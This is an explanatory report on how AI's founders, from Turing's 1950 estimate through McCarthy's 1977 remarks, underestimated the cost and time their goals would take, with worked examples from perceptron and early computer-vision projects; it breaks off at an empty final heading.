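# How early AI researchers underestimated the effort their goals would take, and what this implies for forecasts of general intelligence

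## What was forecast, and how effort is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to reason, learn, see and use language. Between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, several of its founders expected to reach such goals within ten or twenty years, with a few researchers and modest grants. Most of the goals took several times as long and required far more money, labour and computing power than they had planned for.

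People who forecast AI today often hear the argument that researchers were too hopeful before, so they are probably too hopeful now. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked what the original publications supported. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he also found that later writers commonly exaggerate the best-known predictions. A missed date is also a poor measure of error, because the forecaster may have misjudged the size of the task, the resources, or what the goal really was, and these mistakes have different consequences for a forecast made now.

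### AI research from 1956 to 1974

Artificial intelligence took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the workshop, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported it with $7,500 (about $90,000 today). *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, gives the $7,500 figure. This report gives old sums in the dollars of their time, followed by a rounded conversion to today's dollars using the US consumer price index. The index tracks household purchases, so it doesn't reflect the steep fall in the price of computing over the same decades.

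The armed services paid for much of the work in the next six years, on a small scale. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, almost entirely with Air Force money channelled through the RAND Corporation, a research institute. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started in September 1957 with a spoken promise of "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". In return they agreed to supervise some of six graduate students, which made a group of at most ten people besides the secretary. Les Earnest, who later worked at Stanford's AI laboratory, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lester D. “Les” Earnest* (2013) that the world had perhaps two hundred experienced programmers in 1956.

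The scale changed in 1962, when the US defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. By 1965 the office had $15 million (about $160 million today) for computing of all kinds. It concentrated its AI money on MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Stanford University and, from 1966, the nearby Stanford Research Institute, which built the robot Shakey. McCarthy had already moved to Stanford, where the AI project began on 15 June 1963, according to Saildart, an archive of his laboratory's files.

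ARPA gave large, multi-year grants with few conditions. Project MAC, an MIT programme that let many users share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or some $770,000 (about $8 million today), with hardly any specific objectives. This freedom let researchers change direction as their work developed, but it also left few written targets for measuring progress later.

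In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and ARPA's managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after 1966 because of an official committee's verdict on the work, and in 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical review of AI. On Muehlhauser's reading, few experts still discussed general machine intelligence as a medium-term prospect after about 1973.

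The laboratories' computers were large, costly and, by later standards, very slow. Their speed is usually measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions a second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. In *The big freeze*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) charted a rise from 0.1 to 1 MIPS around 1960 in the computers that AI researchers used, then almost no change in the power available to a single AI program until 1990. Stanford's PDP-6 computer began running in the 1960s with no disks and 65,536 words of memory, roughly 0.3 megabytes, which was a lot for the period according to Saildart.

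Most of the programs belonged to what is now called symbolic AI. A programmer wrote knowledge and rules as strings of symbols, and the program combined them step by step until it reached the desired result. This was difficult because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each step. With ten possible moves at each step, a six-step proof has a million candidates and a twelve-step proof has a trillion. Newell and Simon therefore gave their programs heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves but sometimes miss the right one.

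The approach rested on a strong claim about minds. Newell and Simon later wrote that a system of physical symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). Anyone who accepted this could see a small theorem prover as an early version of a general intelligence that needed only more rules and better search.

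Researchers in vision, language and robotics often worked in a blocks world, a test setting of plain, well-lit geometric blocks. Because the blocks had flat faces and straight edges, a program had few features to detect and few ways to fail. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records* lists a film of one such system as it was in the autumn of 1967. A PDP-6 computer took pictures from a television camera, located the blocks and directed a mechanical arm to stack them. The blocks world made progress possible on the computers of the day, but it offered little evidence of how much effort it would take to build a system for a cluttered kitchen. The historian Daniel Crevier, quoted by Muehlhauser, judged that the period's techniques were useless beyond carefully simplified problems.

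### The units of effort

Effort here means whatever a goal consumes before someone reaches it. It comes in three units: money, person-years and computation.

A person-year is one person working full time for one year. Ten people working for two years and forty people working for six months both supply 20 person-years. The unit is useful for old projects because proposals often list the staff even when they don't give a full budget, but a year of work by a first-year student counts the same as a year by a researcher like Marvin Minsky.

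Computation is easiest to count in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers, such as additions or multiplications. Researchers use total FLOP to measure the computation that goes into training a modern AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit data. FLOP measure an amount of computation, whereas MIPS (millions of instructions per second) measure speed. Converting MIPS to FLOP is always rough, because many instructions move data and do no arithmetic on real numbers. The IBM 704, the machine for which McCarthy's group first developed the programming language LISP, could do at most 12,000 additions of real numbers a second. A full year at that speed would have come to about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, but the machine broke down about every eight hours, so its actual total would have been lower.

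Different measures of effort can change at different rates. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that AI researchers used million-dollar computers in the 1970s (very roughly $6 million today) and that by the mid-1980s a workstation of equal power cost tens of thousands. The machine a program needed had become far cheaper, but the program still needed the same amount of computation, so an estimate of effort means little without a stated unit.

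### What the forecasts were about

Accounts of early AI often run together predictions about projects, predictions about single abilities and predictions about general intelligence.

A project forecast gives the date by which a particular group will finish a particular piece of work. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of ARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to a speech-understanding programme, a total of $15 million (about $120 million in today's prices). Whether a project forecast comes true depends on staff, budgets and management as well as on the science.

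A forecast of a narrow ability leaves open who will do the work. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The forecast span, which is the time between the making of a forecast and the date it names, was therefore ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

Other predictions concerned human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Definitions vary by source. A 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists was about intelligence "at the adult human level", whereas the mathematician I.J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest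 person in every intellectual activity. Good's machine is a harder goal than HLMI, so a later date for it would not contradict an earlier date for HLMI.

Some well-known predictions are hard to classify. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell cites this among the field's overconfident predictions. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical settings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This doubt is reasonable but not decisive. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so it would leave some work to people even if machines could do every job. Simon may therefore have meant his prediction literally and still have expected people to keep doing jobs such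 as driving bulldozers.

Success with a narrow ability is, by itself, weak evidence of how close HLMI is. Mitchell revives an old name, the "first-step fallacy", for the assumption that every improvement in a program, however small, lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The comparison goes too far if it implies that narrow work never helps, since LISP and heuristic search served many later projects, but it is a good reason to score forecasts about chess and forecasts about HLMI separately.

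### How a date fails

At a steady rate of work, the time a goal takes equals the effort it needs divided by the effort spent on it each year:

time = effort needed ÷ effort spent per year

Suppose a laboratory plans a program that answers written questions about any newspaper story. It estimates that the work will take 20 person-years and assigns ten people to it, so it expects to finish in 20 ÷ 10 = 2 years.

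A project can take longer than forecast because the task is larger than the planners thought. If it needs 60 person-years of work rather than 20, ten people will take six years rather than two. A project can also run late because it has fewer resources than planned, even if the estimate of the task was right. If the sponsor pays for only four people rather than ten, 20 person-years of work will take five years. A computer that arrives late or is too small for the program also delays the work.

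The planners may also have misdescribed the goal. After two years the staff demonstrate a program that answers questions about the fifty stories they used in building it, but it fails on the next morning's paper. Twenty person-years may have been an accurate estimate for that program, but nobody had estimated the effort needed for what the sponsor wanted. Chess is a historical example. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, reported that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought the essence of great chess would reveal the core of human intellect. Machines eventually mastered the game, but this did not reveal the general principles of intellect.

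Errors in estimating effort and resources multiply. If the invented task needs 60 person-years and the sponsor pays for four people, the work takes 60 ÷ 4 = 15 years, or 7.5 times the planned two, because the task is three times larger than estimated and the staff is 2.5 times smaller than planned (3 × 2.5 = 7.5). An observer who saw only the two dates might conclude that the planners had underestimated the task by a factor of 7.5. With a staff of thirty, the same task would finish in two years, exactly on time, and the observer could miss the threefold error in the effort estimate.

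The relation is only a first approximation. If the rate changes, the total is the sum of the yearly amounts. For example, two people in the first year, six in the second and twelve in the third also supply 20 person-years. People and years are not freely interchangeable either, because newcomers need teaching and some steps must wait until someone has the right idea.

Whirlwind, a computer project outside AI, shows how the causes of an overrun can mix. In the mid-1940s Jay Forrester of MIT planned it as the computer for a Navy flight simulator, a two-year programme costing $875,000 (about $16 million today). According to the National Research Council, by early 1946 he had widened the goal to a general-purpose digital computer that could respond in real time, and the storage tubes he first chose for its memory proved expensive and unreliable. His estimate rose to $1.9 million (about $32 million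 today) in March 1946 and almost $3 million (about $45 million today) by 1947, more than three times the original figure, or a little under three times after inflation. The Navy's research office then planned to cut the annual budget for 1951 from $1.15 million to $250,000 (from about $15 million to $3 million today). Bad estimating can't explain the whole overrun, because the later estimates were for a different machine.

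The founders of AI rarely wrote down enough for such an analysis. In the passages Muehlhauser quotes, neither Simon's forecast of ten years for chess nor Minsky's of a generation includes a budget, so we have to infer the rate of work they had in mind. Newell wrote in 1984 that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". If he and Simon expected less money in 1957 than the field later received, then they underestimated the cost in dollars by more than the missed dates suggest. However, limited computing power may explain part of the delay, which would make their underestimate smaller than the dates suggest. By Moravec's account, laboratories used falling prices to buy more and cheaper machines as funding declined, and a single AI program had about as much computing power in 1990 as in 1960.

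## Early estimates of the total cost of machine intelligence

Most early forecasts of machine intelligence gave a date but did not estimate the effort required. Between 1950 and 1977, however, a few researchers estimated the size of the whole task, in programmers, in dollars or by comparison with a famous project. Their estimates vary widely, and some were large even by the standards of military research. They also concern different goals, from holding a typed conversation to redesigning science.

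### Turing's sixty programmers

The British mathematician Alan Turing made his estimate in 1950, in an essay on whether machines can think. His goal was a machine that could succeed at what he called the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This goal is narrower than HLMI because the machine needs neither sight nor hands.

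Turing worked out the labour from the size of the program. Existing estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits (the zeros and ones of computer memory), and he favoured the low end. He believed that people use only a small fraction of this for the higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, or about 125 megabytes. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so the labour came to:

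10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 days

Turing concluded that about sixty workers, "working steadily through the fifty years", might do the job. That is 3,000 person-years, or a million days of work if each person works 333 days a year. At 250 days a year, a million days of work would take 4,000 person-years.

Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years assumed that programmers would throw no work away. In practice they do, and how much they discard greatly affects the estimate. If they discarded nine digits of program for every one they kept, the same program would take 30,000 person-years.

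Turing considered a memory of 10⁷ digits quite practicable with the techniques of 1950. This was a hundredth of what he wanted, but he expected engineers to close the gap. He saw no need for faster machines, because the parts of a computer that resembled nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did, a difference he called a margin of safety.

In 1961 remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that computers generally do one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's cells are active at once. This difference weakens the argument above. A processor a thousand times faster than a nerve cell could stand in for only a thousand cells by taking them in turn. Shannon estimated in 1963 that the brain has about ten billion cells (the modern figure is 86 billion), which is ten million times as many.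 The comparison is crude, since nobody knew how many cells a typed conversation needs, but it shows that the speed of a single part was a poor guide to whether the whole machine was fast enough.

Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years of work by sixty programmers was for a method he wanted to avoid. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that the starting program would be small, and assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also warned that the first child program was unlikely to be a good one, so experimenters would have to try one after another. He did not estimate how many attempts they would need or how much work this method would take in total.

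### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for far less labor because they promised only partial progress, not a finished intelligent machine. They planned for ten people to spend two months (about 1.7 person-years in total) studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer, so real progress on language alone would have met their goal.

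*人工智能达特茅斯夏季研究项目提案(1955年8月31日)中英对照版* (秦陇纪, 2019) reprints the full 1955 Dartmouth proposal in Chinese and English, including its budget of $13,500 (about $165,000 today). The budget covered six academic salaries of $1,200, two graduate students at $700 each and eight allowances for travel and rent averaging $300, with the rest for a secretary, organisation, extra travel and contingencies. These items add up to only $13,000, so the proposers either added wrongly or left out a line. They also expected Bell Laboratories and IBM to pay their own employees, so the full cost of the summer was higher than the request. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation's $7,500 was for five weeks instead of two months. The organisers had promised a report to everyone on their mailing list, but there was none, according to a 1996 note in the reprinted text, which makes it hard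 to judge whether the summer produced the promised advance.

The proposal is more optimistic in its premises than in its budget. The proposers began with the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". Like Turing, they thought the difficulty was in writing the programs. By 1961 Shannon, one of the proposal's four signatories, thought that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might "require a different type of computer than any we have today".

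Each of the four people who proposed the field's founding workshop also described his own research plans, which were fairly cautious. Shannon wanted to begin with simple, harmless environments and work up in easy stages towards activities such as chess and proving theorems. Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped to design IBM's 701 computer, had worked on and off for about five years on how a machine could show originality. He thought it reasonable either to find out how the brain does it and copy that, or to pick a class of problems that call for originality and try to write programs to solve them. In his view, either approach might succeed eventually, but it was unclear which would be quicker or how many years, or even generations, it would take.

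### Good's price for an artificial brain

I.J. Good was much more willing to name a figure. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or from about 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that someone would build the machine within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. If he put the chance of that at 60%, for example, he also allowed a 40% chance that there would be no such machine before 2059.

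He went on to imagine a machine good enough to design a better one, "say at a cost of $100,000,000" (about $1.1 billion today). He did not make clear whether this would pay for all the research or only for the machine.

In 1962 Good explained how he thought the cost would build up. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, a creature "totally unable to play draughts". Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could match the infant Newton. After some education, this machine would design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars. Written out, the range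 is:

- low: 10^7.7 ≈ $50 million (about $540 million today)
- middle: 10^8.7 ≈ $500 million (about $5.4 billion today)
- high: 10^9.7 ≈ $5 billion (about $54 billion today)

The middle figure is five times Good's guess of three years earlier, which still falls inside the new range. Good was evidently much less sure of the cost than of the time, since he allowed a factor of ten either way on cost but had allowed a factor of only 1.5 on time in 1959.

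Both guesses far exceed a small laboratory's budget. Spread evenly from 1962 to 1978, $500 million comes to about $31 million a year. That is twice what ARPA's computing office had in 1965 for computing of every kind, and about forty times what Project MAC spent annually on AI. The high guess would have required more than $300 million a year. If Good was roughly right about the cost, budgets like ARPA's could not have produced machine intelligence by 1978, however well the research went. Because nobody spent the money on his schedule, the fact that he got the date wrong is poor evidence that he underestimated the cost.

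By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" (1984 to 2004). This central date was sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962. A harder goal explains little of the change, since he already expected the machine he described in 1962 to set off an explosive development in science. Muehlhauser's account of the 1970 forecast includes no new cost estimate, so it isn't clear whether Good had come to think the task was larger or only that there would be less funding.

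### McCarthy's estimates from 1963 to 1977

The evidence about John McCarthy conflicts. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963, he aimed to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", which Moravec considered plausible for the time. Muehlhauser cites this as a sign of the period's optimism. But Moravec's account is a recollection published twenty-five years later, and it includes no budget or document from 1963.

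A document does survive from 1969, six years into the ten. In *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969) told ARPA that a full solution was "unpredictably far off". They wrote that "no one can say how long it will take" to gain the understanding needed to duplicate human intellectual performance, because researchers had yet to make fundamental discoveries. They asked for $1,975,859 (about $18 million today) for eighteen months, or about $1.3 million a year. The money was to continue the research, including a project on the structure of chemical compounds, and they did not estimate the total cost of solving the whole problem. Their admission is more credible because people applying for money have a reason to sound hopeful.

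McCarthy may have begun with a ten-year goal and abandoned it, or Moravec may have turned a general hope into a plan. The 1969 proposal slightly favours the first reading, because McCarthy and colleagues conceded that their largest area of work, the computer's interaction with the physical world, had "gone slower than was anticipated when the project started". They gave two reasons. A suitable time-sharing system, which lets several people use one computer at once, had been harder and more expensive to obtain than expected, and recruiting good computer scientists whose main interest was vision had taken a long time. Both reasons concern resources, so the laboratory may have worked more slowly than planned even if its original idea of how much work vision required was right. The remark about fundamental discoveries suggests instead that nobody knew the size of the task.

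McCarthy's best-known statement on the total effort was reported by a journalist in 1977. McCarthy said that AI required "conceptual breakthroughs", and that one wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The decimals are a joke, but he was serious about the order. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost roughly $2 billion in the 1940s. Three-tenths of that is $600 million, or about $11 billion today, which is roughly twice the middle of Good's 1962 range in today's dollars. The Einsteins can't be priced this way, because a sponsor can't simply order a missing idea, and money spent on engineering before someone has it may buy very little.

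McCarthy therefore estimated that it would take anywhere from five to 500 years. Such wide ranges had appeared before the disappointments of the 1970s. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left about fifteen years for people and computers to work in close partnership, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Such a range is an honest admission of ignorance, but a funder can't plan with it, and almost no outcome within a human lifetime could prove it wrong.

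### Minsky and Papert's Apollo comparison

Four years after McCarthy's proposal, Minsky and Papert, the leaders of MIT's AI laboratory, gave ARPA a more encouraging answer in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973). They rejected the hope that a single principle would explain intelligence as Newton's laws explain the orbits of planets. An intelligence, they held, consists of many separate parts that interact, and researchers had to deal with the parts one by one. They also stated the obvious worry for a sponsor, which was whether there were tens, hundreds, or millions of these problems.

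In their proposal, the laboratory's researchers wrote that intelligence had many subsystems, but fewer than those "engaged in, say, an Apollo mission", and that the topics the laboratory had already considered made up "a significant fraction of what is necessary". They said they were speaking informally, and gave no number of subsystems and no sum of money. They also wrote that they would be surprised if any of their practical milestones took as long as three years.

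Taken as a ceiling, the comparison is not especially modest, because Apollo was one of the largest engineering programmes ever undertaken. The trouble is that a count of parts doesn't fix the amount of work. One part may take a month and another thirty years. The parts also have to work together, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts:

possible pairs among n parts = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

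Going from a hundred parts to a thousand raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. Most pairs may never need attention, but Minsky and Papert expected interaction to matter, since they wrote that the subsystems in their main demonstration combined in a way that was "more than merely additive".

Apollo's engineers could also list most of the subsystems they needed before building them, because they knew what a rocket and a spacecraft had to do. Minsky and Papert had no such list for intelligence, so they couldn't know what fraction of it they had covered. They also had not necessarily solved the topics they had "considered".

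### The estimates side by side

At the Dartmouth salary of $1,200 for two months, a person-year costs $7,200, so Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years comes to $21.6 million in 1955 prices, or about $260 million today. This figure covers only salaries and applies American academic pay to a British estimate, so it is useful only for rough comparison.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Goal | Estimate in its own unit | Sum in today's dollars |
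|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Success at the imitation game | 3,000 person-years | About $260 million (converted from labour) |
| 1955 | Dartmouth proposal | A significant advance on one or more problems | 10 people for 2 months; $13,500 | About $165,000 |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | $100 million; 13 to 30 years | About $1.1 billion |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that can design its successor | $50 million to $5 billion; 1978 | About $540 million to $54 billion |
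| 1963 | McCarthy, as Moravec recalled in 1988 | A fully intelligent machine | 10 years | None given |
| 1969 | McCarthy and colleagues | Full solution of the AI problem | "Unpredictably far off" | None given |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | None given |
| 1973 | Minsky and Papert | The subsystems of intelligence | Fewer than in an Apollo mission | None given |
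| 1977 | McCarthy | Human-like AI | 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project; 5 to 500 years | About $11 billion, without the Einsteins |

The largest sum is more than 300,000 times the smallest. Much of this gap comes from comparing the Dartmouth proposal, which covers a summer's progress, with estimates for a finished machine. Without the proposal, the sums run from about $260 million to $54 billion, a factor of about 200. Good's 1962 range alone spans a factor of 100.

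The small grants of the 1950s are thus weaker evidence than they seem that early researchers expected machine intelligence as a whole to be cheap. The smallest budget was for a first step, and Good gave figures in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for the whole task. The predicted dates are stronger evidence of optimism, especially Good's prediction of 1978 and the ten-year estimate that Moravec attributed to McCarthy.

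None of these figures rested on much analysis. Only Turing gave a calculation that others could check, based on the size of the memory and the daily output of a programmer, and he assumed that no work would be wasted. Good used evolution to infer the order in which the difficulties would come, but he didn't show how he got from there to $500 million. McCarthy and Minsky based their figures on the scale of projects whose designers had known far better what they were trying to build.

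## Vision and robot projects, 1958 to 1973

Early vision and robotics projects are easier to judge than estimates for general machine intelligence, which nobody can fully check until such a machine is built, because the researchers wrote down what a particular machine should do and, in most cases, how soon. Between 1958 and 1973, groups at Cornell, MIT and Stanford set targets that ranged from telling squares from circles to driving a car to the freeway. They did fairly well with plain blocks in good light, but reaching their goals for everyday objects and roads took decades longer than they expected.

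### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted to build a machine that learned to recognise images from examples. The Navy's research office began to support the project in July 1957, more than a year after the laboratory started it. A year later, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the machine, which he named the perceptron, in the laboratory's magazine. He wrote that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without any human training or control.

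A perceptron has a grid of light sensors connected at random to a layer of association units, each of which is active for some images and not others. In the simplest version, one set of units favours the answer "square" and another favours "circle", and the set with the stronger total signal determines the answer. Units gain strength whenever they are active. During training, the experimenter forces the right answer, which makes the units on that side gain strength faster. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the "square" set usually has the stronger signal.

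Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units in each set and 100 training examples of each shape, the perceptron should be right 92% of the time on a figure from its training and 85% on a new one. With unlimited training both rates would settle at 88.7%, and larger perceptrons would come closer to 100%. He argued that the same design could distinguish letters of the alphabet, human profiles and types of aircraft, and that slight changes would extend it to speech. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed all the main predictions of the theory.

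He also wrote that the perceptron as first developed could not form useful classes on its own. Without an experimenter to correct it, it drifted towards giving the same answer to every image. The design with those calculated success rates therefore needed the human training that he had ruled out in his opening paragraph.

The Navy presented the work at a press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958. According to *Mark I Perceptron*, an undated page on a personal website, the demonstration was a simulation that learned in about fifty trials to tell whether marks were on the left or the right. That is a very small part of reading, but *The New York Times* reported it the next day under the headline "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser", as quoted in *The machine that learned too early* (2026), an essay on the same site.

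Rosenblatt's group did build the machine. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the Mark I Perceptron as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors, and *The Perceptron*, an online history, dates its operators' manual to 1960. Small motors turned dials to change the strength of its connections. *The machine that learned too early* reports that it told squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy and the letter X from the letter E with 100% accuracy after 20 training images. These are secondary reports, but even if they are accurate, the tasks were much simpler than reading. X and E are one of 325 possible pairs of capital letters, and a reader must also separate the letters on a page and cope with different typefaces.

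In 1976, eighteen years after the announcement, Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read ordinary printed pages aloud, using methods other than Rosenblatt's. Image recognition today nonetheless relies on his basic approach, with much larger networks that also learn by adjusting the strength of their connections.

### MIT's Summer Vision Project

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, aimed to build "a significant part of a visual system" and split the work into ten tasks for eleven named people. This plan was less naive than a popular story suggests. In the story, Marvin Minsky told an undergraduate in 1966 to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw. People often repeat it as proof that the founders of AI thought vision was a job for one student.

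The story has some basis. The student in it is usually Gerald Sussman, who coordinated the project's meetings and had a share in four of the ten tasks. Others wrote programs to measure colour and texture, find the outlines of regions, describe curves and track which parts of the picture the system had examined. One of them, Leslie Lamport, later became a well-known computer scientist. In a note on his memo *Summer Vision Programs*, he recalls programming for the project in LISP but does not remember the memo itself.

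Papert dated the plan 7 July and set targets for each of the two summer months:

- In July, the system was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Each face would have one uniform colour or texture, and the background would be plain.
- In August, it was to handle similar objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it. After that it would move on to objects like tools and cups.

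The first goal was to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The final goal was to name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

The plan has no budget, but its staff list gives an upper limit on the labour. Eleven people working full time for two months would supply 22 person-months, or about 1.8 person-years, close to the Dartmouth workshop's 1.7. The true figure was probably lower, since some of the eleven acted partly as advisers.

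The July target was reasonable. In their 1973 proposal to ARPA, Minsky and Papert recalled that programs written at MIT in 1965 and 1966 could already build towers from real blocks, as long as the lighting was clear and no block hid another. The August target was much harder, because a cup has curves and highlights, and many of the edges on a cigarette pack are only printed.

Four years later, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that current systems worked well only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean", with very simple objects and few shadows or reflections. Analyzing a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones was still a goal. They added that they "scarcely understand textures at all", although the first of Papert's ten tasks had included functions for measuring texture. In 1973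 one of their students was still working out how to describe "simple" objects like bottles and cups.

The laboratory continued to work on vision in between. The 1970 proposal cites five doctoral dissertations on the subject from 1968 to 1970. If each took three years, together they took 15 person-years, about eight times the labour available that summer.

### Why vision was hard

A camera gives a computer a brightness value for each point in the picture. Most early researchers planned to turn these values into named objects in stages. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) listed five typical stages: remove random errors from the picture, strengthen its features, extract edges and corners, group these into objects, and identify the objects. They judged that, with very few exceptions, such attempts had been "rather fruitless".

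#### From brightness to edges

An edge usually shows up as a sudden change in brightness. Suppose a row of six points crosses from a dark background to a bright block:

- brightness: 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80
- change from each point to the next: 0, 0, 60, 0, 0
- change in those changes: 0, 60, −60, 0

The pair of opposite values in the last row marks the edge. The method does not mark smooth shading as an edge, because a surface that brightens steadily, such as 20, 30, 40, 50, has equal changes of 10, so its last row is all zeros.

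Arnold Griffith, a doctoral student at MIT, tried to detect the edges of three dull white cubes against a dark background, taking 1,000 brightness measurements along each scan line. The cubes' outer edges gave a clear signal. Where two white faces of the same cube met, there was often only a thin highlight, which a coarser scan could easily miss. A reflection of one cube in another, a spot of dirt on a corner and the boundaries of shadows on the background produced false signals.

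Some real edges produced signals as weak as those from dirt and reflections. No single setting let a program detect all the real edges without also mistaking dirt and reflections for edges, even in a scene that the researchers had arranged to be easy.

#### From edges to regions

The next stage joins edges into closed outlines, each around one region of the picture. If an edge is missing, two regions merge. Textures such as grass or brickwork have edges everywhere, so they break the picture into hundreds of tiny regions.

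At Stanford, McCarthy and colleagues worked on a way to control how finely a program divides a road scene. Each possible division has a cost, and the program looks for the cheapest one:

cost = sum over all regions of (a × perimeter + b × area × inhomogeneity + 1)

Inhomogeneity measures how much the brightness or colour varies inside a region. The numbers a and b set how heavily the program penalises long boundaries and mixed regions.

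For example, let a be 1 and take a tree that covers 100 units of area. Suppose that as a single region it has a perimeter of 40 and an inhomogeneity of 5. As two regions, crown and trunk, it has perimeters that add up to 60 and an inhomogeneity of 1 in each. The costs are:

- one region: 40 + 500b + 1
- two regions: 60 + 100b + 2

If b is 0.01, one region scores 46 and two score 63, so the program, which picks the lower score, treats the tree as a single blob. If b is 0.1, the scores are 91 and 72, so it separates the trunk from the crown. With a much larger b, it would pick out individual leaves.

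The best value of b depends on what is in the scene, which is what the program is meant to identify. A small b seems right for a road scene because a driver can treat a tree as a blob, but it might also merge a grey dog with the grey road behind it.

#### From regions to objects

One object usually appears as several regions, such as the three visible faces of a cube, and a vision program has to group the regions that belong together. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE, written at MIT, did this well for drawings of flat-sided objects by using clues from the points where lines meet. For instance, when a near block partly hides a far one, the far block's edge stops at the near block's outline and the lines form a T.

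SEE needed a good line drawing. If the earlier stages had missed an edge inside an object's outline, SEE could report two objects as one, or one as two. It also often failed on walls of similar blocks, where neighbouring blocks shared too many edges. McCarthy and colleagues thought its success had partly misled the field, because "it sent people on a quest for the perfect line drawing program". They had concluded that working strictly upwards from points to objects was not the best method.

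#### From objects to names

Occlusion, the hiding of one object by another, also interferes with the final stage. Suppose a program is matching part of a picture to its model of a man, and a post hides part of his sleeve. Without other information, the program will look for more sleeve on the far side of the post and reject the match if it finds a hand. To accept the hand, it needs the information that sleeves end in hands. Minsky and Papert gave the example of a picture on a wall. A program with no information about what a picture frame means may count the painted objects among the contents of the room.

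#### How the errors combine

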